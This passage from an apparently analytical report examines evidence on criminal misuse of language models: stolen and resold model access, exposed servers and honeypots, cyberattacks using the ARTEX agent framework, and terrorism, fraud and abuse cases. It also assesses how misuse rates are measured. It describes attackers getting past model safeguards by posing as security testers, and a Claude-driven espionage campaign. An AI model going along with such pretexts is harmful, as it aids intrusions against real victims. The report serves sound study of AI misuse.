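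Zenity writes in its wider summary that attackers are running agents "against live third-party targets". That overstates the evidence, since the detailed account describes only one live target, and the attack on it did not go ahead.

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a longer case that the security company Sysdig observed on an exposed server. On 12 June 2026, someone connected a hacking program to the server and used it for about eight and a half hours. The program used the model to identify a target's software, look for known weaknesses and attempt a break-in. Its developer added new stages during the day and returned with the improved version two days later.

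Every target was on a private practice network, so Clark concludes that the program was still in development. Its purpose is unclear, and Clark accepts that it could have legitimate uses, even though taking the computing power was illegal. The program requested three closed models by name, as well as several open-weight ones, including an uncensored version of Llama. Clark infers that the program's author had switched from a paid service to the exposed server to avoid paying.

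In the summer of 2026, a Symantec honeypot captured a more openly criminal set of instructions. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the instructions directed the model to look for vulnerable systems, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The honeypot recorded the instructions but didn't carry them out. It logged more than 127,000 requests in all, most of them scanning, attempts to use stolen keys, or searches for exposed configuration files.

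None of these accounts documents harm to a third party, partly because a decoy that blocks requests or gives saved answers can't be used to complete an attack. The evidence shows that people have tried to use exposed servers for hacking, but not how often they succeed on real servers. The owners are unlikely to know either. As Clark observes, someone who leaves a server exposed is usually not watching it, and might notice only that the machine was working harder than usual.

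### Stolen and resold access

Security companies call the theft of model access "LLMjacking", a term that Sysdig coined in 2024. Sysdig applies it to stolen passwords and API keys as well as exposed servers. The evidence of harm is stronger for stolen keys, because the thieves run up bills that the victims can see.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that its security subsidiary Mandiant investigated. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some of these cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that the total reached $1 million at some organisations. These are losses to real companies, whereas the honeypots recorded only attempts. But the amounts come from selected cases, so they don't show how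 common the thefts are. A large bill is also weak evidence of the thief's purpose, and Sysdig notes that early thieves used stolen access for college homework.

Some thieves sell the access to others. Cohen and Fogel describe an operation in which automated scanners found exposed servers, a second system tested them, and an online marketplace sold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40 to 60 percent. They connected the tests to the marketplace through its infrastructure and found that the tests usually came two to eight hours after public scans. This evidence makes the link credible, but it doesn't establish how much of the marketplace's supply came from hijacked servers or what customers did with the access. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) mentions another service that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use and that Google believes runs on stolen keys.

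The customers may not know that the access is stolen. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises a case from August 2026 in which someone added a honeypot to a list of "free" models. The honeypot received a real programming session, including the user's files and working directories. That user was probably a victim too, since a malicious operator could have read or altered everything that passed through the server.

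In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' stolen API keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The company concluded that they had collected the keys from public websites, and in December it sued ten unidentified people.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four of the defendants in a civil case, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In an amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that the group changed what the hosted services would produce, resold access, and gave customers instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. If the allegations are accurate, the people in the images suffered a kind of harm that no honeypot has recorded.

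The models in this case were closed, but their safeguards did not prevent the misuse. Microsoft could still examine its own records and work out whose keys the group had used. A court also allowed it to seize a website the group relied on, and members' reactions to the seizure helped expose some of them. If the group had run an open-weight image generator on a private computer, Microsoft would have had no account records to start from.

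### Who the scans and honeypots miss

Honeypots mostly attract people who search widely for free or vulnerable servers, and they may be more tempting than a typical exposed machine. Kaspersky's honeypot advertised a capable uncensored model and a tool that appeared to provide passwords, so the number of attempts on it is a poor guide to the number on an average server. Honeypots may also undercount experienced intruders, because some of them check for decoys. By the third week of Kaspersky's experiment, one scanning program had begun sending simple abstract questions to tell a live model from saved replies.

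Scans and honeypots can also distort each other's results. Censys discarded half its hosts as probable decoys. When it sent questions to the rest, any decoy it had missed would have recorded Censys as an intruder. Totals from different companies are hard to compare because some count sessions and others count requests or attack attempts. Most of these companies also sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to emphasise the threat.

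Private use is the largest gap in what honeypots and scans can detect. Someone who runs a model on a laptop never contacts a honeypot, and a scan won't find the laptop unless it accepts connections from the internet. The same is true of a criminal group with a properly secured server. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of installing open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where commercial AI providers could not see its requests. A honeypot would not have recorded this, because intruders with their own models had no need to look for an exposed one.

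## Documented cases of misuse

Honeypots and scans mostly record attempts. Evidence of harm comes from individual cases that police, courts, security companies and journalists have pieced together. This evidence varies a lot in quality, from a stranger's boast in a chat room to files from an attacker's own server. Many reports name the software an attacker used but not the model behind it.

### How to judge a case

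Four questions help to establish what a case can prove:

- **Did the act happen?** A request, a plan and a completed crime are different events, though news reports often run them together.
- **Did the person use a language model?** Fluent emails and tidy code are weak evidence, because people can write those too.
- **Which model was it, and where did it run?** A model's name answers only half of this. DeepSeek publishes model weights but also sells access to its models, so "DeepSeek" could mean a private copy or an account that the company can close.
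- **Did the model affect the outcome?** The person might have done the same thing just as quickly with a search engine, ordinary hacking software or another model.

The evidence behind each answer falls roughly into four grades. The lowest is an unchecked claim, such as a boast on a forum. The second is a researcher's observation of the person doing something, such as sending requests to a decoy server. The third is a forensic finding based on what the act left behind, such as a malicious program, a seized phone or a provider's logs. The highest is a court record, but only after a guilty plea or a verdict, since charge sheets and civil complaints contain one side's allegations.

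It is better to grade each answer than the case as a whole, because the grade can differ from one question to the next. For example, a conviction may establish that a man stalked someone but leave it unclear which model he used. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, instead gives each person it catches misusing its models a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the person's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. A single score may help a company decide whom to investigate first, but it can't replace separate answers, because a skilled criminal who got little help could score about the same as a beginner who got a lot.

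### Malware that asked a hosted model for commands

Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported one of the clearest cases involving an open-weight model. On 10 July 2025 it learned of suspicious emails sent to government authorities. The senders used compromised accounts and posed as ministry officials, according to The Hacker News (2025). The emails carried a malicious program called LAMEHUG, which sent requests to Alibaba's open-weight coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's hosted service. The model returned commands for the program to run on the infected computer.

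MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, describes the program as the first known malware to build a language model into its attack in this way. The entry attributes the program to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, but CERT-UA's alert, quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*, makes that connection with only "a moderate level of confidence".

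Investigators had the malware itself, so there is forensic evidence of which model and service it used. Its requests went through Hugging Face, which could have blocked the accounts behind them, so the deployment was subject to some control. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder, is an ordinary coding model, not an uncensored one. One variant of the malware had "AI_generator_uncensored" in its file name, but this was probably a disguise.

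The model's contribution is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* quotes IBM threat researchers as saying that the method lets attackers change tactics during an intrusion without sending new malicious code, and that it might make the malware harder to detect. But LAMEHUG sent the model fixed descriptions that its developers had written in advance, so they could have written the commands themselves. The model could vary the commands' wording, which may help the malware evade software that looks for known code, but it could do little to change the plan. The reports establish that officials were attacked but not that the attackers stole anything.

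### The attack on the European Commission

An attack on the European Commission in October 2026 had clearer consequences, but investigators have disclosed less about it. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October, confirmed it four days later and took several applications offline, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). Martin (2026) writes in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the disruption reportedly lasted more than ten days and affected payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. Some of the disruption resulted from the Commission's own precautions.

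A Commission spokesperson said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff as a whole. This does not rule out a smaller breach, and the Commission notified affected individuals.

The Commission's spokesperson confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but declined to name it. The name ARTEX comes from an unnamed EU official, who told Politico that the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions had identified the tool, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). None of these reports identifies a model.

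Reports often describe ARTEX as open-source, which refers to the tool's own code and not to the models it uses. That code directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, including the closed models Claude and GPT as well as DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Grok. An attack using ARTEX could therefore run entirely on a closed model.

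The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable and cheap, and had no visible guardrails when attackers presented the work as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses). A DeepSeek model is therefore a reasonable guess for the Commission attack, but a pattern across many attackers doesn't establish which model one of them used or where it ran. Low prices matter most to people who pay a provider for each request, so many of these attackers may have been using hosted services that could have cut them off.

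The victim's records may not show which model the attacker used. On 5 December 2026 the FBI widened its warning to other AI attack software. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) lists signs of ARTEX in particular, such as its name appearing in file names or network traffic. Those signs identify the attack software, but investigators usually need the attacker's server or a provider's logs to identify the model.

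### Intrusions where investigators identified the models

Attackers, like owners of self-hosted models, sometimes expose their own servers by mistake. One such mistake helped the security company CrowdStrike investigate a Chinese-linked espionage group that it calls Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The server running ARTEX intermittently exposed the group's tools, target files and transcripts of the AI agents' work, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). Transcripts are unusually good evidence because they record what the agents did.

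The group targeted more than 200 organisations but appears to have broken into far fewer. CrowdStrike reported extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely one at a third, and another at an interior ministry in the Middle East. It did not cite confirmation from any government or victim. The evidence of harm is forensic, but it comes from a single company that sells protection against such attacks.

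There is more evidence for the theft from South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes infrastructure from a campaign that ended in stolen data, and the FBI says the attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Claude Code among the AI systems involved. Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike suspects a 26-year-old in Guangdong but cannot confirm the link.

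Doubt about the suspect does not weaken the evidence of the theft. The mix of models is a bigger problem for using the case as evidence for or against open models. Claude Code runs on a closed model, while GLM-5.3 is available both as a download and through its developer's API. Assigning responsibility would require knowing which model did which part of the work and where each one ran.

Attackers used a similar mix of models against FortiGate devices, which organisations use to protect their networks and give staff remote access. In early February 2026, a misconfigured server exposed attack software that used both DeepSeek and Claude, according to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leverage DeepSeek and Claude to Attack FortiGate Devices Worldwide* (2026). In what appears to be the same campaign, Amazon found that a Russian-speaking attacker had compromised more than 600 devices in over 55 countries,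 according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, which is mainly about a separate break-in that relied on closed models. The FortiGate attackers also possessed stolen configuration data, so the models were not their only advantage.

State-backed hackers have used a closed model for similar work. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises Anthropic's November 2025 report on a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations. The group got around Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, and Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the operation. Anthropic said a small number of the intrusions succeeded. It could estimate Claude's share because it ran the model and had the records.

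Other attackers use stolen credentials to run their models. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services. The groups used the stolen keys to run lightly controlled deployments of the models that searched for more keys.

British and American officials describe the effect of these tools somewhat differently. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that attackers combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency also said the tools provide "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". It sees the gains in speed, persistence and cost. The FBI puts more weight on skill and warns that people with little expertise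 can now carry out complex intrusions, some of which gained privileged access in under three hours.

Both can be right if the tools add a lot to what a beginner can do and mainly save an experienced attacker time. But none of these cases includes a comparable attack without a model, so they can't show how much of the damage depended on the model.

### The ransomware that came from a university

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET said it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. ESET found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis. PromptLock used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, through Ollama, to write scripts that could search a computer, copy files and encrypt them.

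The evidence was excellent on some of the four questions. ESET had the code, which named the model and relied on a self-hosted copy that OpenAI could neither monitor nor withdraw. Criminal use of the program would have been a clear case of misuse through an uncontrolled deployment. ESET said that the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, and that it had not seen the program used in an attack. But many readers would take "first AI-powered ransomware" to mean that someone had committed a crime with it.

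Researchers at New York University then recognised the program as their own. They had built it for an academic study of how ransomware might use a language model and had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, so no criminal was involved and no one was attacked. ESET updated its account to say that the program came from the researchers.

PromptLock is evidence of what could happen, and any list that counts it as an attack is wrong. The mistake was easy to make because code shows what a file can do, but often not who wrote it or whether anyone has used it. CERT-UA could tell that LAMEHUG had been used in an attack because it also knew of the emails that had carried the malware to officials.

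A better-supported ransomware case had emerged by June 2026. *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026), by the security company ZeroFox, links an AI-assisted toolkit to known ransomware deployment and data theft. ZeroFox thinks the criminals used AI mainly to coordinate their work and support experiments, while people reviewed the attempts to evade security software. The criminals presented the project as authorised security testing, probably to get around the model's safeguards. They would have had little need for that pretext with an uncensored model.

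### Terrorism and other violence

The largest collection of violent cases comes from Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet. Its tracker contains more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". The organisation links these cases, which involve at least 11 AI tools, to more than 70 deaths.

The tracker covers mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so some of the attackers may have had no political aim. "Linked" also does not mean "caused". If an attacker asked a chatbot about one part of a plan and later killed ten people, the tracker could count all ten deaths, even if the answer made no difference. A few attacks with many victims could account for most of the deaths.

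The totals also don't separate cases involving open-weight models from those involving mainstream chatbots, and the number of tools doesn't show the split. All 11 tools could be popular chatbots, or one chatbot could equally account for 20 cases and several open-weight models for one each. The tracker is good evidence that violent people use AI, but its figure of 70 deaths is not a death toll for open models.

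Several of the better-documented cases involve ChatGPT. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a paper by Broekaert and Clarke for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes an arrest in Vienna in April 2025. Police suspected that an 18-year-old inspired by the Islamic State was planning to target the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Investigators found ChatGPT logs with violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plot. The model used and the requests made are well established, and no attack took place.

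India's National Investigation Agency filed a charge sheet in May 2026 over a bombing in Delhi the previous November, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. The charge sheet reportedly alleges that the main accused used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make an explosive device. This is the prosecution's account, and because it mentions both sources, it doesn't show that ChatGPT supplied anything the accused couldn't have learned from YouTube.

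Broekaert and Clarke also mention the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations, but in Broekaert and Clarke's view the company did not respond appropriately. OpenAI at least had an opportunity to intervene, which nobody would have had if the attacker had used a model on a home computer.

Most of the evidence on terrorists' use of open models is talk. Michigan Public carried a report from the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, that a user in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy a named building in the United States. The post doesn't establish that the user had such a model, received a usable answer or intended to act.

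Broekaert and Clarke saw similar posts on the Islamic State's main chat server. One user recommended locally run models because no company could report the questions to the police, and another claimed to have generated "flawless" code with one. Two other researchers have suggested that al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel may be using open models to modify drones. They inferred this from what the drones could do, and Broekaert and Clarke say the claim needs more evidence.

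In 2025, by contrast, the magazine of the Islamic State's Afghan branch published advice on AI that mainly covered cloud-based chatbots and appeared to recommend one with strong privacy promises. The magazine didn't discuss planning attacks with AI.

Both think-tank papers predict that AI will gradually improve existing terrorist methods. CSIS calls the likely result "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups have little money and can't risk many failures, so they prefer methods that already work. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A chatbot can organise information for an inexperienced attacker, but it can't supply practical experience or composure under stress. CSIS therefore expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent but to add few sophisticated attacks.

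Broekaert and Clarke largely agree but worry more that small gains could add up. Islamic State supporters have used AI mostly to make and translate propaganda. There is little evidence so far that it has won the group more recruits, but even a handful more could have lethal consequences. Broekaert and Clarke also consider locally run models an under-studied danger, since terrorists may accept a weaker model in return for privacy.

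The known cases fit the gradual view. The Delhi attack was a bombing and the Tumbler Ridge attack was a shooting, both long-established methods. It is still unclear whether a chatbot told the attackers anything they couldn't have found elsewhere, an issue experts raise in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*. Broekaert and Clarke point out that police often don't disclose foiled plots, so the small number of public cases may be due more to secrecy than to terrorists rarely using AI. That is a good reason not to treat the known cases as a complete count, but it doesn't show how many are missing.

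### Fraud

Fraud has far more victims than terrorism, but fraud cases provide less evidence about which models were used. A scam message looks much the same whichever model wrote it, and a prosecutor can prove deception without establishing what software the fraudster used. The FBI has received thousands of complaints that mention AI, but these also provide little evidence about the models involved.

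Some of the best evidence comes from people who worked in scam operations. In September 2025 Reuters published an interview with a Kenyan man who had been held in a scam compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border. He said workers there used ChatGPT, a closed model, to write convincing messages to their victims. This is first-hand testimony about real fraud, but it doesn't show how much money the messages brought in, or whether the workers could have done as well with scripts and translation software.

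The evidence on open models is weaker. Michigan Public describes an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which one user asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended software that removes them. A security company observed the exchange, so there is evidence of interest in misuse, but no indication of whether the first user followed the advice, made a call or took anyone's money.

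ARTEX has also been used in attempted fraud. Greig reports that one campaign used live deepfakes, or AI-generated video of a person, to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. The deception relied on video, so the case provides little evidence about the misuse of text models.

### Harassment and sexual abuse

At least one well-documented case of harassment by chatbot has reached the courts. In early 2025, a Massachusetts man agreed to plead guilty to cyberstalking a university professor, according to court documents reported by The Guardian. He had used CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, two companion services that let customers design their own chatbots. He gave the bots the professor's personal details, including her home address, and had them pose as her in sexual conversations with strangers and invite the strangers to her home.

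A plea agreement is strong evidence that the acts took place and that chatbots were involved. It is less clear which models the two services used, since such services can run on open-weight or closed models. Both were lightly controlled deployments if their moderation was weak. The chatbots let the man impersonate his victim in many conversations at once. But he stalked her for seven years, starting well before these services existed, so he didn't need them to do it.

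A leak from another companion service, Muah.AI, gives a rare view of what customers ask for when they expect few restrictions. The technology news site 404 Media reported in October 2024 that a hacker had taken the service's database, including instructions customers had written for their chatbots. Troy Hunt, who runs a website that tells people when their data has leaked, found about 1.9 million email addresses in the database and tens of thousands of references to children, many of them in sexual instructions.

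The leaked instructions are direct evidence of requests, which makes them stronger evidence than a claim or an advertisement. Sexual material about children counts as misuse under the definition used here, even when it is fictional. Hunt's figures come from searches for words and phrases, so they don't count customers or conversations. One customer could have written the same phrase hundreds of times, and some mentions may have been rules against such content. The database can't show whether any of these customers went on to abuse a child.

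The hacker told 404 Media that Muah.AI consisted of several open-source projects stuck together. If that is right, the service probably ran on open-weight models, but the company still operated it and could have blocked the requests. Its weak moderation is therefore a better explanation for what customers could do there than the openness of any model.

Microsoft's lawsuit over sexual images of celebrities, by contrast, involved closed models and stolen keys.

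### Deployment and the limits of the record

In none of these cases was a confirmed harm traced to a model known to be running in an uncontrolled deployment. The closest case is the one in which Google suspects a China-linked group of installing open-weight models inside hacked cloud systems. PromptLock would have counted if criminals had built it. One explanation is that many criminals prefer hosted models, which tend to be more capable and require no expensive hardware.

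The other explanation is that cases are discovered through records that an uncontrolled deployment rarely leaves. Investigators identified the models in these cases from provider logs, exposed servers, malware that contacted a hosted service and a suspect's chat history. A careful criminal who runs a model on an encrypted laptop may leave none of these traces. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

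| Case | Type | Best evidence | Model and deployment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, Ukraine, 2025 | Cyberattack | Forensic | Open-weight Qwen on Hugging Face's service | Attack on officials; no confirmed theft |
| European Commission, 2026 | Cyberattack | Victim's confirmation; anonymous source for ARTEX | Not identified | Services disrupted for over ten days |
| South Korean banks, 2026 | Cyberattack | Forensic | Open-weight and closed models; locations unclear | Data on about 67,000 people stolen |
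| Vapor Panda, 2026 | Espionage | Forensic, from one company | DeepSeek and another commercial model; locations unclear | Intrusions at several ministries |
| FortiGate devices, 2026 | Cyberattack | Forensic | DeepSeek and Claude; DeepSeek's location unclear | Over 600 devices compromised |
| Claude espionage, 2025 | Espionage | Provider's logs | Closed model on its developer's service | About 30 targets; a few intrusions |
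| Models in hacked cloud systems | Espionage | Google's suspicion | Open-weight; uncontrolled if confirmed | Break-ins; the models' role is unclear |
| PromptLock, 2025 | Research, not misuse | Forensic, then its makers' account | Open-weight gpt-oss-20b, self-hosted | No attack |
| Delhi bombing, 2025 | Terrorism | Charge sheet | ChatGPT, closed | Bombing; the model's effect is unclear |
| Vienna arrest, 2025 | Terrorism | Forensic (chat logs) | ChatGPT, closed | No imminent plot |
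| Islamic State chat room | Terrorism | Unchecked claim | "Uncensored" model; location unknown | No known act |
| Scam compound | Fraud | Worker's testimony | ChatGPT, closed | Real fraud; the model's effect is unclear |
| Massachusetts stalking | Harassment | Plea agreement | Companion services, lightly controlled | One woman harassed for years |
| Muah.AI leak, 2024 | Sexual content about children | Leaked database | Companion service, lightly controlled | Harmful requests; further abuse unknown |
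| Microsoft lawsuit | Sexual images | Civil complaint | Closed models reached with stolen keys | Alleged harm to the people depicted |

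## The share of use that is misuse

The documented cases show that people misuse language models, but not how often. The list of cases could look the same whether one request in a thousand were harmful or one in ten million. Calculating a misuse rate requires both the number of misuse events and the total number of messages, conversations, users or servers. Most published figures include only one of the two.

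### How the unit changes the answer

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports how often signs of suicidal thoughts or planning appear, both by user and by message. About 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Only 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, even though that count includes implicit signs. The rate for users is higher because one message is enough to count someone, however many ordinary messages that person sends. Rates of misuse depend on the unit in the same way.

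The gap between the rates of misuse per message and per user depends on how concentrated the misuse is. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 messages each, and 100 of the 100,000 messages are harmful. The rate per message is 0.1 percent. If 100 different people sent one harmful message each, the rate per user is 10 percent, but if one person sent them all, it is 0.1 percent.

A small leak of real prompts gives an even wider range. In March 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) looked for exposed servers running llama.cpp, a free program for running open-weight models, and found about 400 online at any one time. On 117 of them, anyone could open a debugging feature that displays users' prompts. Fifty of those showed a standard test question and 44 showed nothing.

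Three of the others ran long erotic role-plays. UpGuard checked two of these once a minute for 24 hours and recorded 952 different messages in 108 scenarios. Both servers had produced sexual role-play about fictional children, who appeared in five of the scenarios. This is misuse under the definition used here, but the misuse rate could be almost anything:

| Unit | Involving children | Total | Rate |
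|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed llama.cpp servers | At least 2 | About 400 | At least 0.5% |
| Servers with readable prompts | At least 2 | 117 | At least 1.7% |
| Servers logged for a day | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Scenarios | 5 | 108 | 4.6% |
| Messages | 5 to 750 | 952 | 0.5% to 79% |
| Users | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The range for messages is wide because UpGuard doesn't report how many belonged to the five scenarios. The longest scenario had 150 messages, so the five together could have had up to 750. The number of users is also unknown, since each server could have had one user or dozens.

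The 4.6 percent figure describes one day on two servers that UpGuard chose because they were heavily used for erotic role-play. It is easily misquoted as the share of all open-model use that involves child abuse material. The leak is still better evidence of use than the system prompts that SentinelOne read on other exposed servers, because it contains the messages themselves.

### What people use open models for

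The largest study of open-model use comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to hundreds of different models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Role-play made up about 52 percent of open-model tokens and programming 15 to 20 percent.

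The study sorted requests by subject and had no category for misuse, so neither figure is a misuse rate. Its role-play category combines games, creative dialogue and adult content, and its programming category could include malware. Across open and closed models, 15.4 percent of role-play tokens had an "adult" label. If that share also held for open models alone, adult role-play would be about 8 percent of their use, and much of it would be lawful. Closed models are also used for role-play, and handled 42 percent of it in the study's final weeks.

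OpenRouter's labeling method would also miss some misuse. Aubakirova and colleagues never saw the text and relied on labels from a Google classifier, which OpenRouter ran on about 0.25 percent of prompts and responses. The sample included only customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, and someone planning a crime has good reason to refuse. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or roughly 250 tokens, while the average prompt had grown to more than 6,000 tokens, so a harmful request near the end of a long prompt would not have affected its label.

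Measuring misuse as a share of tokens also gives little weight to misuse that takes only a few words. Programming requests often contain more than 20,000 tokens, whereas a request for a phishing email might use 500 in all, so one large programming request would count as much as 40 phishing emails. Token shares are still useful for estimating computing costs.

The study also leaves out anyone who runs a model privately. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the ones people most often host themselves, so the use of small models could be growing even while their share on OpenRouter falls.

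### Older public chat logs

Two collections of conversations from 2023 and 2024 let researchers read what people typed. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, recorded between April and August 2023 on a public demonstration site and on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) warns that the collection contains a lot of adversarial and explicit prompts because many visitors were probing the models. An automatic classifier will probably flag a request for a bomb recipe even if the person only wanted to see whether the model would refuse.

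The English part of the collection has 777,453 conversations and 1,498,473 user messages, an average of fewer than two per conversation. The misuse rate per conversation can therefore be at most about twice the rate per message. In a collection of long conversations, the difference could be much larger.

WildChat offered free access to OpenAI's closed models to people who agreed to share their conversations. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) dates the first million conversations to between April 2023 and May 2024. WildChat's creators used two automatic classifiers to look for toxic content, one of them OpenAI's moderation tool. *WildChat* (2024) reports that 88.51 percent of the user messages this tool flagged were sexual. Excluding sexual content would cut the tool's toxicity rate by almost nine-tenths, but it could also leave sexual material about children out of the count.

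A later version of WildChat shows why toxicity is a poor substitute for misuse. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the public version has 3.20 million conversations after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones, so almost a third of all the conversations were toxic by this measure. Reading that share as a misuse rate would be a serious mistake, partly because many of the earlier flags were for sexual content and a few users may have produced most of the toxic conversations.

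There is evidence of such concentration in the remaining conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 677,000 of them, which came from 3,099 internet addresses, an average of 218 each. The other 1.83 million addresses averaged 1.4. If the toxic conversations also came from addresses with 218 each, about 7,100 addresses, or roughly 0.4 percent of the total, would account for a third of the conversations. How the toxic conversations were actually distributed across addresses is unknown, and an address is only a rough guide to a person.

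These logs are best treated as a record of past use. The models are old, and the users knew that others might read their messages. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) also cites evidence that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they dominate a random sample of Microsoft Copilot users.

### What providers detect

The companies that run closed models see far more use than any researcher, but they mostly publish counts of misuse without figures for total use. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from a reported 1.45 million in the previous six months. It doesn't give the number of accounts in use. The bans would be about 11 percent of 100 million accounts, or about 1 percent of a billion.

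Even with a denominator, the total would not give a misuse rate. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region, and one person can open many accounts. Some bans are also mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same six months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 percent of appeals and 0.4 percent of all bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would be mistakes. The real number is probably lower, because people banned by mistake have more reason to appeal.

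More detailed figures about banned users can also be misleading. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They found that 560 of them, or 67 percent, had used AI to develop malware. The researchers chose these accounts because they knew enough about what the users had done. The 67 percent is therefore a share of selected offenders and does not measure how many Claude users write malware.

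Reports of child sexual abuse material are easier to interpret but measure something different. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, between January and June 2026. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period. The difference doesn't establish that ChatGPT users are more likely to offend, because the two services differ in features and number of users.

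The number of reports can also exceed the number of offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or piece of content, according to an earlier company report on child safety. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* states that the company reports uploads of abuse material as well as requests to generate it. At Anthropic, 84 percent of the reports came from matching files against a database of known abuse images. Uploading such an image is a serious crime, but it is a different act from asking a model to write abusive text.

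OpenAI also counts organised groups. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. The count covers investigations that OpenAI chose to publish, and a network could have a handful of accounts or hundreds.

One OpenAI claim does compare harmful use with beneficial use. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports the company's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them, with millions of scam-detection interactions a month. If "millions" means at least two million, and both sides of the ratio use the same unit, this implies that people use ChatGPT to run scams more than 600,000 times a month. Misuse could still be a tiny share of all use, because the comparison leaves out conversations unrelated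 to scams.

Dividing these counts by figures from OpenAI's studies of ordinary use would not solve the problem. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* sorts messages into 53 categories, but it excludes banned users and anyone under 18, so the people most likely to have misused the service are missing from the sample.

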